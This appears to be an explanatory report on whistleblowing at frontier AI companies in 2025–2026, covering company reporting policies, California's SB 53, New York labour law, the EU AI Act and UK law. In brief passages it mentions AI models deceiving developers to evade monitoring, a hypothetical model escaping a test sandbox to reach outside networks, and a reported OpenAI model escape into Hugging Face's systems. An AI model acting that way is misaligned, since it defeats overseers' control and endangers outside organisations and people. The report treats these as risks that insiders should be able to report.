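The table compares the rules of five companies. OpenAI's column follows the 13-page policy that OpenAI (2026) adopted on 12 January. Anthropic's column covers only breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for testing and securing dangerous models, because its policy on other wrongdoing is internal. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have not published a full policy, so their columns rely mostly on what they told the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on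 safety. The institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025) has the answers from Google DeepMind and xAI, and its *AI Safety Index* (2026) has Meta's answers and the scores in the last row.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | Yes | Partly | Only a code of conduct | Only a code of conduct | No |
| Who may report | Staff, contractors and others working for it; in the EU also former staff | Employees, board members and apparently research partners | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Current and former staff, contractors, partners, suppliers | Employees |
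| About what | Misconduct, and any risk of harm from its AI | Breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | Illegal acts, safety concerns, misleading statements about AI | Illegal acts, safety concerns, misleading statements about AI | Illegal acts |
| To whom | Manager, HR, Legal, Compliance, security staff or the Integrity Line | Responsible Scaling Officer, or the President if the report concerns that officer | Ethics officer, Legal, HR, a board member or an outside provider | Internal channels; under planned rules, AI-risk reports reach the Chief AI Officer | Manager, Legal or HR |
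| Anonymously | Yes, and the company can reply | Yes | Yes | Yes, under the planned rules | Yes, but with no stated technical safeguards |
| Who investigates | Compliance, Employee Relations or security teams | Internal staff | Internal staff | Internal staff | Internal staff |
| Feedback owed | Misconduct: reply in 2 business days, update in 30 days. Safety: notice when the review ends | No published deadline | Reply in 7 days, update in 30, outcome in 90 | No published deadline | No deadline |
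| Outside disclosures allowed | Any government authority; the press in limited cases in the EU | Regulators and apparently outside AI safety bodies | Regulators, press and civil society in some circumstances | Government authorities | Regulators |
| Use of the procedure published | No | No | No | No | No |
| Policy score out of 10 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

OpenAI's answers to the survey are a reason to be careful with Google's. One question was whether a company's policy protects people who go to outsiders such as regulators, journalists or civil-society groups when internal channels fail. OpenAI chose "full" protection and added a note that its policy specifically covers government agencies. But the policy mentions the press as a permitted recipient only in its EU appendix, and only in limited circumstances. Elsewhere it lists media leaks as misconduct. Google also chose "full", but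 outsiders cannot compare that answer with its internal policies.

OpenAI's policy goes well beyond the general laws in one respect. The company promises not to retaliate against an employee who raises a safety concern, even if it involves nothing illegal, as long as the employee reasonably believes it needs more attention. At xAI, the same employee would have internal protection only if she suspected a violation of law.

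However, a promise in a company policy is weaker than a statute. As AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) explains, such policies usually don't give employees rights that a court will enforce, and at-will employment contracts normally preserve the employer's discretion to dismiss them.

### An anonymous report from submission to closure

Suppose an engineer at OpenAI thinks the tests planned for the next model are too short to show whether it can break into other companies' computers. Five people have seen the test plan. She decides to report her concern anonymously on Monday 2 March 2026. The steps in this example come from OpenAI's policy.

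OpenAI asks staff to raise safety concerns in ordinary discussion first, and to escalate any that nobody is dealing with. An employee who follows that advice and later reports anonymously may be easy to identify, because her manager has already heard the argument from her.

She writes the report on her own phone through the Integrity Line, an online and telephone service OpenAI introduced in April 2024. OpenAI says it cannot access metadata that would identify her. This should stop the company from tracing her connection, but what she writes can still identify her. If she quotes the planned length of each test, anyone who reads the report will know that its author is one of five people. If she opened the plan an hour before submitting the report, the access log could narrow the five to one.

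The Compliance department, which runs the line, must then classify the report. If the report alleges misconduct, OpenAI aims to acknowledge it by Wednesday. The company checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews people. If the report raises a safety concern, Compliance reviews it with experts, and the company says this is not a formal investigation. Only the policy's misconduct section includes deadlines.

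The difference between a safety concern and misconduct can depend on intent. Failing to comply with the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's rules for testing dangerous capabilities, is an example of a safety concern, but intentionally breaking a safety policy is misconduct. The engineer can see that the tests are short, but she probably can't tell whether someone knowingly broke the rules by shortening them, which she would need to allege to get an investigation.

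Compliance treats her report as a safety concern and looks for someone who understands the tests. The people who understand them best probably designed them or sit near her, so they have a reason to defend the plan and may recognise her phrasing. Compliance can also send her questions through the line. She doesn't have to answer, but the review may stall if she refuses. If she answers that she saw only the first draft, she may narrow the possible authors from five to two.

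The review asks whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. Compliance can conclude that they are and close the matter. It can also pass the concern to senior leadership, to an internal Safety Advisory Group or to the board's Safety and Security Committee. The engineer can't choose between them, and the policy describes no appeal. If senior leaders set the launch date that made the tests so short, escalation may simply take her complaint to them. (A misconduct case has a similar weakness, because the investigator discusses the findings with HR and then takes them to "the appropriate manager for alignment on outcome".)

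Finally, Compliance tells her that the review has ended. OpenAI may check for retaliation 30 to 45 days later in some kinds of case, such as harassment, but it doesn't list safety concerns among them. If her manager has guessed that she wrote the report and gives her a poor performance review in May, her anonymity makes retaliation harder to prove. She would have to show that he knew or suspected the report was hers, and he can say that it had no name on it.

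### How outsiders rate the policies

The Future of Life Institute scored 29 features of each policy from 0 to 10, grouped them under five headings and averaged the results. It took most of the features from international standards, including the EU's whistleblowing directive, and added some specific to AI. It based the scores on public documents and the companies' answers, up to 3 June 2026. It gave a 0 to any feature it had no information about.

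The ranking of the top three means very little. Google's score rose from 4.9 in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Quality Analysis* (2025) to 5.6, although Google told the institute that nothing had changed since the previous survey. That 0.7-point rise is more than twice the gap between first and third place. Meta's rise from 2.2 to 4.7 is also hard to interpret, because Meta answered the survey in 2026 but not in 2025. The institute may only have learned more about rules that Meta already had.

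Some individual scores look wrong. OpenAI got 0 for anonymous two-way communication, though its policy describes it. It got 10 for having a separate channel for reports about senior executives, but AIWI found no separate process for these in the policy. If both scores are mistakes, they cancel out. For protecting people who report AI risks to regulators and outside AI safety bodies, Anthropic and Google got 10, while OpenAI and Meta got 0. OpenAI's 0 is too low because its policy protects reports to regulators, though it doesn't protect employees who go to an independent safety group.

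All nine companies in the index scored 0 for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work, having an outsider certify them, and monitoring for retaliation for a year after a case closes. Some may do these things privately.

The institute also looked at how companies treat critics in practice, and noted that Meta was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement against Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy who wrote a critical memoir. An emergency arbitration ruling forbids her to promote the book or disparage the company, and she faces a $50,000 fine for each breach. A Meta employee deciding whether to speak up would probably give her case more weight than the company's respectable policy score.

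Specialists in whistleblowing law and practice helped AIWI compare OpenAI's 2024 whistleblowing policy with the EU directive and with principles from the anti-corruption group Transparency International. AIWI sent OpenAI 13 recommendations, and OpenAI replied that it was already rewriting the policy. By AIWI's count, the 2026 version at least partly addresses eight of the 13, including three of the five that AIWI considered critical. It remained unclear how independent Compliance is of Legal, HR and the executives. Only the EU appendix requires a reporter's consent before anyone other than authorised staff learns her identity. AIWI also listed duties under California's new AI law, SB 53, that the policy doesn't mention, such as monthly updates to the person who reported.

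These reviews are based on documents, and a different method can give a very different result. For example, AIWI cites an evaluation of more than 70 companies' whistleblowing systems in the Netherlands that placed Google among the bottom three.

### Whether employees trust the procedures

There is little good evidence on how employees view their companies' reporting procedures. AIWI interviewed current and former employees and contractors of leading AI companies, and reports that a large share did not know about or understand their company's system. Its research also suggests that employees suspect a report would achieve nothing, or that the procedure is a trap. At least one former insider said that managers automatically found out who had taken the training on internal reporting. In an anonymous survey, another insider expected "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation".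 AIWI gives no sample sizes for these findings, and people who distrust their employer are probably more willing to talk to a whistleblowing organisation. The interviews are therefore good evidence that such distrust exists, but not of how common it is.

AIWI has also designed a survey with Coventry University for staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta. Every question is optional, including the one about the respondent's employer. To keep out impostors, AIWI recruits through channels that help it verify where people work, asks about details that only insiders would know, and removes contradictory answers. It promises to collect no metadata but also plans to monitor metadata on how people complete the survey, which may worry the most cautious employees. AIWI intends to publish a report, but its percentages may not represent the whole workforce because respondents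 choose to take part.

*AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reported a study in which 82% of AI workers kept quiet about safety concerns in meetings because they feared for their reputations. This figure does not measure trust in reporting procedures at the five companies in the table. Someone who stays silent in front of colleagues might still use an anonymous line, and many "AI workers" do not work closely with the most capable models.

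### Why companies want to hear first, and when the executives are the problem

OpenAI tells staff that internal reports let it understand problems early and learn from them, and argues that safety concerns take a lot of context to evaluate. Both points are reasonable. An official who receives the engineer's warning would have to learn how the tests work before judging whether they are long enough, while a manager could extend them that afternoon. Secrecy also matters, and OpenAI (2026) distinguishes raising concerns from revealing trade secrets and cites the national security implications of its technology.

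Companies also have a less advertised legal incentive to encourage internal reports. *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026), by the law firm Debevoise, points out that a company gets credit from the US Justice Department for reporting its own misconduct only if the department doesn't already know about it. The department also offers awards to whistleblowers, so the company and the whistleblower each have a reason to report first. An internal report gives the company time to investigate and decide whether to disclose the misconduct, which can benefit the public if it does.

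These procedures assume that the people who receive a report want to fix the problem, but those people may have caused it. In the version of Anthropic's policy that AIWI described in December 2025, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, who was then Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of the company. Reports about him went to the President. Meta's planned rules send all AI-risk reports to its Chief AI Officer, among others. Neither arrangement works well for a complaint that the whole leadership decided to launch too soon.

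An independent board committee could help if employees can reach it without going through management. Company lawyers aren't a substitute, because their duty is to the company. For this reason, the National Whistleblower Center, an advocacy group, generally advises insiders to avoid internal channels, especially where the legal department handles reports.

AIWI supports that warning in its Anthropic article by stating that 95% of the retaliation cases documented by the SEC involved people who had reported internally first. But in 2021, about 75% of the people who received SEC awards had also tried internal channels first, so such people would make up most of the retaliation cases even if internal reporting carried no extra risk. The two figures come from different groups of people, so they can't be used to calculate the extra risk. AIWI's review of six named tech whistleblowers found that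 all six had tried internal channels before going outside, and that each case led to some change at the company. But like the studies of corporate fraud, the review leaves out employees whose managers quietly fixed the problem.

Turner, Scorah and Koch (2026), in *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, argue that under voluntary self-policing a company shares only what it wants to. Koch runs AIWI, so he has a professional stake, but the absence of any published figures on internal reports supports their point. OpenAI could publish how many safety concerns Compliance received in a year, and how many reached the board, without revealing secrets.

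### Who can help outside the company

A lawyer can offer the strongest confidentiality. Attorney-client privilege generally prevents courts from forcing a lawyer or client to reveal what they told each other in confidence to get legal advice. The privilege doesn't cover the underlying facts, so a company that sues the engineer can still ask her under oath which files she copied. If she is worried about something dangerous but legal, the federal trade-secret immunity may not cover showing documents to a lawyer, so it is safer for her to describe the problem in general terms first and ask the lawyer before handing over the test plan.

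Money is often the next difficulty. According to AIWI's *AI Whistleblower Defense Grants*, legal fees in retaliation cases commonly range from $20,000 to $200,000. Three groups offer both free legal advice and grants, and all three allow an anonymous first consultation or help people who have not yet disclosed anything:

- LASST runs a legal defence fund specifically for AI safety whistleblowers. It pays for outside lawyers and other costs of legal proceedings, but not for living expenses, and covers only US legal issues.
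- Psst can also help with living expenses, security and mental health care. Its encrypted "Safe" lets workers deposit a concern, and Psst looks for others who have reported something similar so that they can come forward together.
- The Signals Network has supported whistleblowers since 2017, often in cooperation with the media. It can provide safe housing and help with a career change, and about a third of its roughly 40 cases in one recent year came from tech.

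The Safe may be especially useful in a small team. If three of the five people who saw the test plan come forward together, the company cannot as easily dismiss their concern as one person's grudge, and it gains less from identifying a single source. But this works only if the others also contact Psst. According to AIWI's profile, Psst has experience with concerns about conduct that may not be illegal.

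Whistleblower Aid is a better fit for someone who expects a major legal fight. It represented Frances Haugen, who disclosed internal Facebook documents, and Peiter Zatko, Twitter's former security chief. AIWI estimates that about half of Whistleblower Aid's cases are in tech. The group charges only a small share of any SEC award.

Conversations with AIWI itself are not privileged. AIWI warns people who contact it for a referral to leave out the details of their concern, because a court could later order their disclosure. Its expert advice service, *Third Opinion*, tries to avoid this problem by never asking for confidential information. The engineer submits a question through Tor, a network that hides where a message comes from, and helps to choose independent experts. AIWI relays the questions and answers, so the experts don't learn who she is. According to *Launching Third Opinion*, the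 experts must agree to keep the exchange confidential before they see the question. This agreement binds them but doesn't have the legal force of privilege.

The service suits general questions. She could ask whether a week of testing is normally enough to find out if a model can attack computer networks, which any expert could answer without knowing her employer. Asking whether her company's own results are alarming would mean revealing them, so her lawyer can consult a technical expert instead, which may extend attorney-client privilege to the expert's communications.

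## 2025 to 2026: whistleblower laws in force in California, New York and Europe

Newsom signed California's SB 53 on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after vetoing SB 1047, and the new law took effect on 1 January 2026. It was the first state law to give some employees of AI developers their own whistleblower protections. New York's legislature considered similar protections but dropped them, partly because the state already had a general law covering many of the same warnings. The European Union extended its general whistleblower rules to its AI law in August 2026. The United Kingdom still relies on a statute from 1998.

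### Whom SB 53 protects

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to frontier developers, which it defines as those that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These companies may not retaliate against a covered employee, meaning "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

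- someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, and this causes death, injury or property damage
- a catastrophic risk, which the law defines separately, results in actual harm
- the developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

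A researcher who tests models for hacking ability is clearly a covered employee, and a security engineer who guards the weights probably is too. A recruiter isn't, and a product engineer who comes across an alarming log probably isn't either. The law doesn't specify whether "responsible" refers to a person's job description or to the work she actually does. An engineer who helped with two safety reviews last year might have to argue in court that she was covered before anyone considered her warning.

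The definition excludes independent contractors because they are not employees. SB 1047 would have covered them, along with unpaid advisers who assessed the same risks. Excluding contractors matters because AI companies often hire outside specialists to attack their models before release, and these specialists may be the first to find a hazard. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reported that late amendments to SB 53 had narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics wanted.

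One argument for a narrow definition is that people who work on these risks are better placed to judge them. But the company decides who has safety duties, and giving those duties to 40 people instead of 400 reduces the number of employees this part of the law protects.

### What a covered employee may report

SB 53 protects employees who report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety arising from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, the part of SB 53 that imposes safety duties on developers. The employee needs reasonable cause to believe that her information shows the danger or violation.

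A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do at least one of three things in that incident: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or, without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. A fall in the value of shares doesn't count as property damage, and harm from separate incidents can't be added together to meet the threshold.

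Sayidali and colleagues criticise this threshold and prefer the federal standard of a "substantial and specific" danger, which has no minimum number of victims. Their criticism is fair for the first subject, but the second has no such threshold. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. No frontier developer may make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its models. If a company commits in its framework to an outside review before certain tests and a manager skips it, a covered employee can report this without estimating how many people might die.

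Other employees are protected too, because Section 1102.5, California's general whistleblower law, covers any employee who reports a legal violation, and SB 53 confirms that this includes violations of the new act. For most staff, this probably matters more than the new protections themselves, because a broken safety promise that was once only embarrassing may now be illegal. It helps less when a company words its framework vaguely, since it is much harder to show that a company broke a promise to take "appropriate precautions" than a promise to isolate a model from the internet.

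### Who may receive the report

A covered employee may report a problem to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct it. She can also use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. The law does not list reporters, outside evaluators or state legislators. It also doesn't define "federal authority", so it is unclear whether a member of Congress qualifies.

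SB 53 requires California's Office of Emergency Services to set up a way for developers and members of the public to report critical safety incidents, but the law's whistleblower protections oddly don't cover reports to that office. An employee who reports there would have to rely on section 1102.5, which covers only reports about violations of law, so she would be safer sending the same report to the attorney general.

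The act protects a report to a colleague who investigates only if that colleague is also a covered employee. Section 1102.5 has no such condition. A report to a company lawyer or personnel officer might therefore be unprotected if that person investigates complaints but has no responsibility for safety incidents. A court could well decide otherwise, because the legislature instructed courts to interpret the act liberally, but a cautious employee would copy in her manager.

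The attorney general may pass an employee's report to the legislature, the governor, other state agencies or the federal government, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. The public can't obtain the report through a records request.

### The anonymous procedure

Developers above the $500 million revenue threshold must let covered employees report anonymously inside the company. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates on the investigation and any action they have taken. At least once a quarter, they must share each report and their response with the company's officers and directors, except any accused in that report.

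The process SB 53 requires improves on the one OpenAI's published policy describes for safety concerns, which lets the Compliance department close a matter without sending it to the board. But SB 53 doesn't require an independent investigator or set a deadline for finishing, so a company could apparently comply by telling an employee every month, indefinitely, that it is still investigating.

An employee may use the procedure if she believes "in good faith" that there is a danger or violation, but the ban on retaliation protects her only if she has reasonable cause for that belief. An honest employee with poor evidence could therefore make a report that the company has to process, yet have no protection under SB 53 if the company identifies and punishes her.

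### Proof and remedies

An employee who sues under SB 53 gets the same contributing-factor test as under section 1102.5, and the company bears the stricter burden of proof. The court can award her lawyers' fees if she wins.

She can also ask a judge for a temporary order while the case continues, and needs only to show reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. The judge must consider the chilling effect on other covered employees in deciding whether to grant it. The order stays in force if the company appeals. It could help someone whose visa or unvested equity depends on her job, since a victory three years later might come too late. The company may still dismiss her for conduct unrelated to her claim.

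SB 53 also bars companies from using contracts or policies to prevent these reports, and requires them to tell covered employees about their rights. But its civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies to large developers that fail to publish or report required information, make misleading statements or breach their own frameworks. Retaliation isn't listed, and might incur the penalty only if the company had promised in its framework not to retaliate.

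### New York's general law

New York's Labor Law 740, listed on the State Senate's website as *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*, covers employers in every industry. It protects an employee who discloses, or threatens to disclose, an activity, policy or practice that she reasonably believes is illegal or "poses a substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety". A dangerous activity doesn't also have to be illegal.

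Until an amendment passed in 2021, New York's whistleblower law protected employees only if the conduct they reported was both illegal and a specific danger to public health. According to a 2025 decision from the New York State Unified Court System, courts had routinely dismissed cases in which the illegal conduct created no such danger. Legislators wanted to protect people who reported matters such as tax evasion or sexual harassment, so they made either condition enough. This also protected people who report a danger that breaks no law, years before anyone proposed an AI safety bill in the state.

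The law covers current employees, former employees and individual contractors, whether or not safety is part of their job. They may report to a supervisor or a public body. Public bodies include courts, regulators, police, Congress, state legislatures, and the individual members and employees of those legislatures, such as a state senator's assistant.

Before going to a public body, she must normally make a good-faith effort to tell a supervisor and give the company a reasonable opportunity to fix the problem. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes that the supervisor would conceal the evidence or already knows and won't act. She can also skip it if a child's welfare is threatened or if telling the supervisor might lead to physical harm.

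The employee has two years to sue and can ask for a jury. A court can order the company to give her back her job and to pay her lost wages, her legal costs and a civil penalty of up to $10,000. It can add punitive damages if the company acted wilfully or maliciously. Under the statute, threatening to report an employee or her family to the immigration authorities also counts as retaliation, which may matter to the many AI researchers who are foreign citizens.

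California's standard of proof is more favourable to the employee than New York's. New York's law gives the employer a defence if it acted for reasons other than her report, and does not require it to prove this by clear and convincing evidence. A New York judge can also order her to pay the company's legal fees if her case had no basis in law or fact.

### How the RAISE Act lost its whistleblower section

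Assemblymember Alex Bores and state senator Andrew Gounardes sponsored the RAISE Act, New York's law on frontier AI. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026), one of the four demands in Bores's original memo was that companies "not fire employees that flag risks".

The March 2025 version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) would have protected anyone who told the developer or the state attorney general about an "unreasonable or substantial risk of critical harm", even if the company was obeying the law. Critical harm meant the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or at least $1 billion in damage. The protection would have covered contractors, corporate officers and unpaid advisers who worked on these risks. A company could have owed up to $10,000 to each employee it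 punished for reporting.

The legislature removed the section before passing the bill that June. Bores said his office believed "most (if not all)" of the conduct it covered was already in the Labor Law, according to MultiState's *New York Governor Must Decide Fate of AI Safety Bill* (2025). He was mostly right. Unlike the deleted section, Labor Law 740 has no minimum number of victims and lets employees go to legislators. But the deleted section would have helped unpaid advisers and people who wanted to go to the attorney general without first telling a supervisor.

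Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 on condition that the legislature amend it to follow SB 53 more closely, and she signed the amendments in March 2026. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), a law firm's summary, attributes the removal of the whistleblower section to these amendments. But the section was already missing from the final printed version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), the version that the legislature passed and Hochul first signed. The replacement text, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), copied much of SB 53 but not its protections for employees.

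The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will then help whistleblowers indirectly, as SB 53 does in California, because any employee will be able to report violations of it under Labor Law 740.

### The European Union's three stages

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. From 2 August 2026, the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence, extends that protection to people who report breaches of the Act itself. The Law Society of Ireland's *EU sets up whistleblower tool for AI Act* noted that before then, they were protected only if their report also concerned a field that the directive already covered, such as product safety, consumer protection or privacy.

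The directive covers a much wider group than SB 53, including contractors, trainees, volunteers, shareholders, job applicants, former staff and colleagues who help someone report. People who report must have reasonable grounds to believe their information is true, but their motive doesn't matter.

The first stage is an internal report. Companies with at least 50 workers must have a reporting channel, acknowledge a report within seven days and give feedback within three months of the acknowledgement. The second stage is a report to a public authority, and workers may start there without telling their employer.

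The third stage is public disclosure, for example through the press. The directive protects people who go public after reporting to an authority, whether or not they reported internally first, if nobody took appropriate action in time. It also protects people who go public immediately because they reasonably believe there is an imminent or obvious danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same applies if they reasonably believe that reporting to the authority would expose them to retaliation or is unlikely to work, perhaps because someone may destroy the evidence or the authority is colluding with the company.

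If the employer then harms her, a court must presume that her report was the reason unless the employer proves that it had other, justified reasons. She may reveal a trade secret if she meets the directive's conditions and reasonably believes that doing so is necessary to expose the breach. She can't sign these rights away, so an exit agreement like OpenAI's from 2024 could not legally have stopped a worker in France from disclosing a breach that the directive covered.

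### The AI Office's reporting tool

Reports about the most capable models should usually go to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises developers of general-purpose AI. In November 2025 it launched an encrypted online reporting tool for people who work with these developers. According to CADE's *European Commission introduces new channels for reporting AI Act violations*, the office also runs a complaint tool open to any person or organisation and a channel for companies that build products on other developers' models.

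A whistleblower can stay anonymous and still answer the AI Office's questions. According to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*, the office confirms receipt within seven working days, tells the person within fourteen whether it is the right authority, and reports on any follow-up within three months, or six in exceptional cases. For someone who used the tool to report an AI Act breach before August 2026, this confidentiality was generally the only protection.

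An engineer in San Francisco can write to the AI Office, but European law would do little to stop her American employer from dismissing her. SB 53 wouldn't help either, because it doesn't cover reports to foreign regulators.

The directive's weakness is that it covers only breaches of law, though these include breaches that haven't happened yet if the whistleblower reasonably suspects they are very likely. This limit matters less for AI than it might seem, because the AI Act requires developers of the highest-risk general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks to the public, so failing to deal with a danger can itself be a breach.

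### The United Kingdom

The UK left the EU before member states had to apply the directive. Its own law, the Public Interest Disclosure Act 1998, protects workers who disclose dangers, even when no law has been broken. The worker must reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest and that it tends to show that someone's health or safety is "likely to be endangered".

She can tell her employer or a lawyer under those conditions. She can also tell a regulator on an official list if the matter falls within its remit and she reasonably believes the information is substantially true. Members of Parliament are also on the list, for any matter that a listed regulator covers. No listed regulator has a specific remit for frontier AI, so she might have to go to the Health and Safety Executive, which deals with dangers to the public from work activities.

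Stricter conditions apply if she tells anyone else, including a reporter. She must not be acting for personal gain, and going to that person must be reasonable in the circumstances. Usually, she must also have already raised the matter with her employer or a regulator, or have good grounds to fear retaliation or a cover-up. Parliament relaxed some of these conditions for "exceptionally serious" failures.

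### One warning in four places

Suppose an engineer who builds test environments learns on a Wednesday that her company will test a new model's hacking skills the following Monday. The environment has one filtered connection to the internet, and she thinks the model could find a flaw in the filter and reach other organisations' computers. Nobody has broken a law. She puts the chance of an escape at 20%. Most escapes would cost a few million dollars to clean up, but she thinks one in 50 would disable hospital systems and kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, which makes the chance of such a disaster 0.4%.

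In San Francisco she is probably a covered employee, because containing a model is part of managing the risk of losing control of it. SB 53 requires the risk of mass harm to be "material" but doesn't give a number. A safety engineer at a nuclear plant would consider 0.4% for a single test intolerable, while a company lawyer might call it remote. If she writes only about the clean-up costs, she describes damage far below $1 billion, so she should explain how an escaped model could reach a hospital. If the company's framework promises to isolate models during such tests, she can also report the plan as a likely violation, although her case would be stronger once the test had started.

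In New York, she must be reporting a danger to public health or safety, but she doesn't need to predict 50 victims. A threat to other companies' data alone might not qualify. If she tells her manager on Wednesday and he replies on Thursday that the test will go ahead, she can reasonably believe that he knows about the danger and won't act, so on Friday she can write to the attorney general or her state senator.

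In Dublin, her warning needs to concern a likely breach of the AI Act. She could argue that the company hasn't properly assessed or reduced the risk of losing control of the model. The company could answer that the act excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. In the Commission's view, however, developers of the highest-risk models must manage serious risks throughout a model's life, including during development. Until a court decides, her protection for a warning about an unreleased model is uncertain. It would be stronger if the company were testing an update to a model it already sold in Europe.

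If she uses the AI Office's tool on Wednesday, the office may not even confirm receipt until after the test. That delay would help her argue that the danger was imminent enough to justify going to a reporter, but a court might consider a 20% chance of escape too low.

The difficulty in London is the word "likely". In 2004, in a case about a possible breach of law, an employment appeal tribunal interpreted it as more probable than not, and a 20% chance of escape falls short of that. She could reply that the test would endanger people by exposing them to the risk, even if it probably wouldn't injure anyone, just as a driver who runs a red light endangers pedestrians he doesn't hit.

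The table shows how these rules apply to her warning, assuming she has reasonable grounds for it and the company's framework doesn't forbid the test.

| Where she works | Manager | Regulator | Legislator | Outside evaluator | Reporter |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, with safety duties | Yes, if the risk of mass harm is material | Same condition; attorney general or federal authority | State: no. Congress: unclear | No | No |
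| California, without safety duties | No | No | No | No | No |
| New York | Yes, if people are in danger | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | Yes, normally after telling a supervisor | No | No |
| EU | Probably, if a breach of the AI Act is very likely | Same condition | Probably not | Probably not | Only if the conditions for public disclosure are met |
| UK | Probably | Probably, if it has the right remit | An MP, on the same matters | In limited cases | In limited cases |

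An outside evaluator is the hardest recipient to classify. An organisation such as METR might understand the engineer's warning faster than any official on the list, but a private message to an evaluator is neither a report to an authority nor a disclosure to the public, so even the EU directive does not clearly cover it. The message's legal status could differ if the company had appointed the evaluator to receive reports on its behalf.

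### Enforcement so far

No court appears to have ruled on a retaliation claim under SB 53's new sections by early December 2026. California hasn't published a count of employees' reports either. The attorney general must publish anonymised totals every year from 2027, but only for reports his office has reviewed, so the totals won't show how many employees used their companies' internal procedures.

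The law's safety duties have received more attention. In September 2026, *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reported an allegation by the Midas Project, a watchdog group, that OpenAI had released its Astra models without publishing risk assessments it had committed to, including for loss of control. This is only an allegation, but an employee with evidence of such an omission could take it to the attorney general under either SB 53 or section 1102.5.

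The escape of an OpenAI model into Hugging Face's systems exposed a gap in those duties. Pho (2026) reported in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that SB 53 didn't cover the incident, and that Wiener considered the narrower law a mistake. Under the act, a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. When a company has no duty to report an escape, officials may depend on an insider to report it, and the insider may have trouble showing that the danger met the law's threshold. Chen (2026) reported in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* that OpenAI called for the state to amend SB 53 and "expand safeguards".

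In mid-November 2026 California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI, accusing it of misleading and endangering the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The suit also calls the company a public nuisance (Scripps News, *California AG calls OpenAI a 'public nuisance' in new lawsuit*, 2026). If the accusations are true, some employees probably had relevant evidence before the state did.

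In Europe, the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the AI Act on 2 August, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements on 2 August* (2026). Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins* (2026) explains that the AI Office prefers to begin with what it calls technical compliance dialogues, so a whistleblower's report may first lead to a private conversation with the developer. The office doesn't appear to have published how many whistleblower reports its tool has received. New York's new AI office must publish annual reports from 2028, but the RAISE Act requires them to count safety incidents and doesn't require them to count warnings from employees.

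## January to early October 2026: internal warnings, resignations and open letters

The best-known disputes at AI companies between January and early October 2026 became public through open letters, a post on X, a magazine essay and newspaper stories based on unnamed sources. These laws don't protect any of those channels.

### The firing of Ryan Beiermeister

In October 2025 Sam Altman announced an "adult mode" that would let ChatGPT produce erotica. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, spoke out against it. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence, according to The Currency's *OpenAI executive who opposed adult mode fired for sexual discrimination*, which reposted part of a *Wall Street Journal* report.

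OpenAI told Beiermeister it fired her for sex discrimination against a male colleague. TechSpot's *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT adult mode fired* says the colleague himself accused her, and that the decision was reportedly unrelated to any issue she had raised. Beiermeister responded under her own name: "The allegation that I discriminated against anyone is absolutely false." Gizmodo's *OpenAI Safety VP Reportedly Fired for Sexual Discrimination Against Her Male Colleague* makes clear that the order of events comes from the *Journal*'s anonymous sources.

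Even if outsiders knew whether she had discriminated against anyone, they couldn't tell whether OpenAI had retaliated, because a company can use a true accusation to get rid of a critic or fire someone in good faith over a false one. It would help to know when the colleague complained, whether the people who decided on the dismissal resented her objections, how OpenAI treated other executives who faced similar accusations, and whether others who disliked adult mode just as openly kept their jobs. Most of this is in personnel files, which the company has a decent reason to keep closed because they also concern the colleague.

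It is equally unclear whether the law protected what she said about adult mode. Section 1102.5 probably covered her if she told a superior that the feature would break a law protecting minors, but it didn't if she argued that it was a bad product.

### The warnings before the Hugging Face breach

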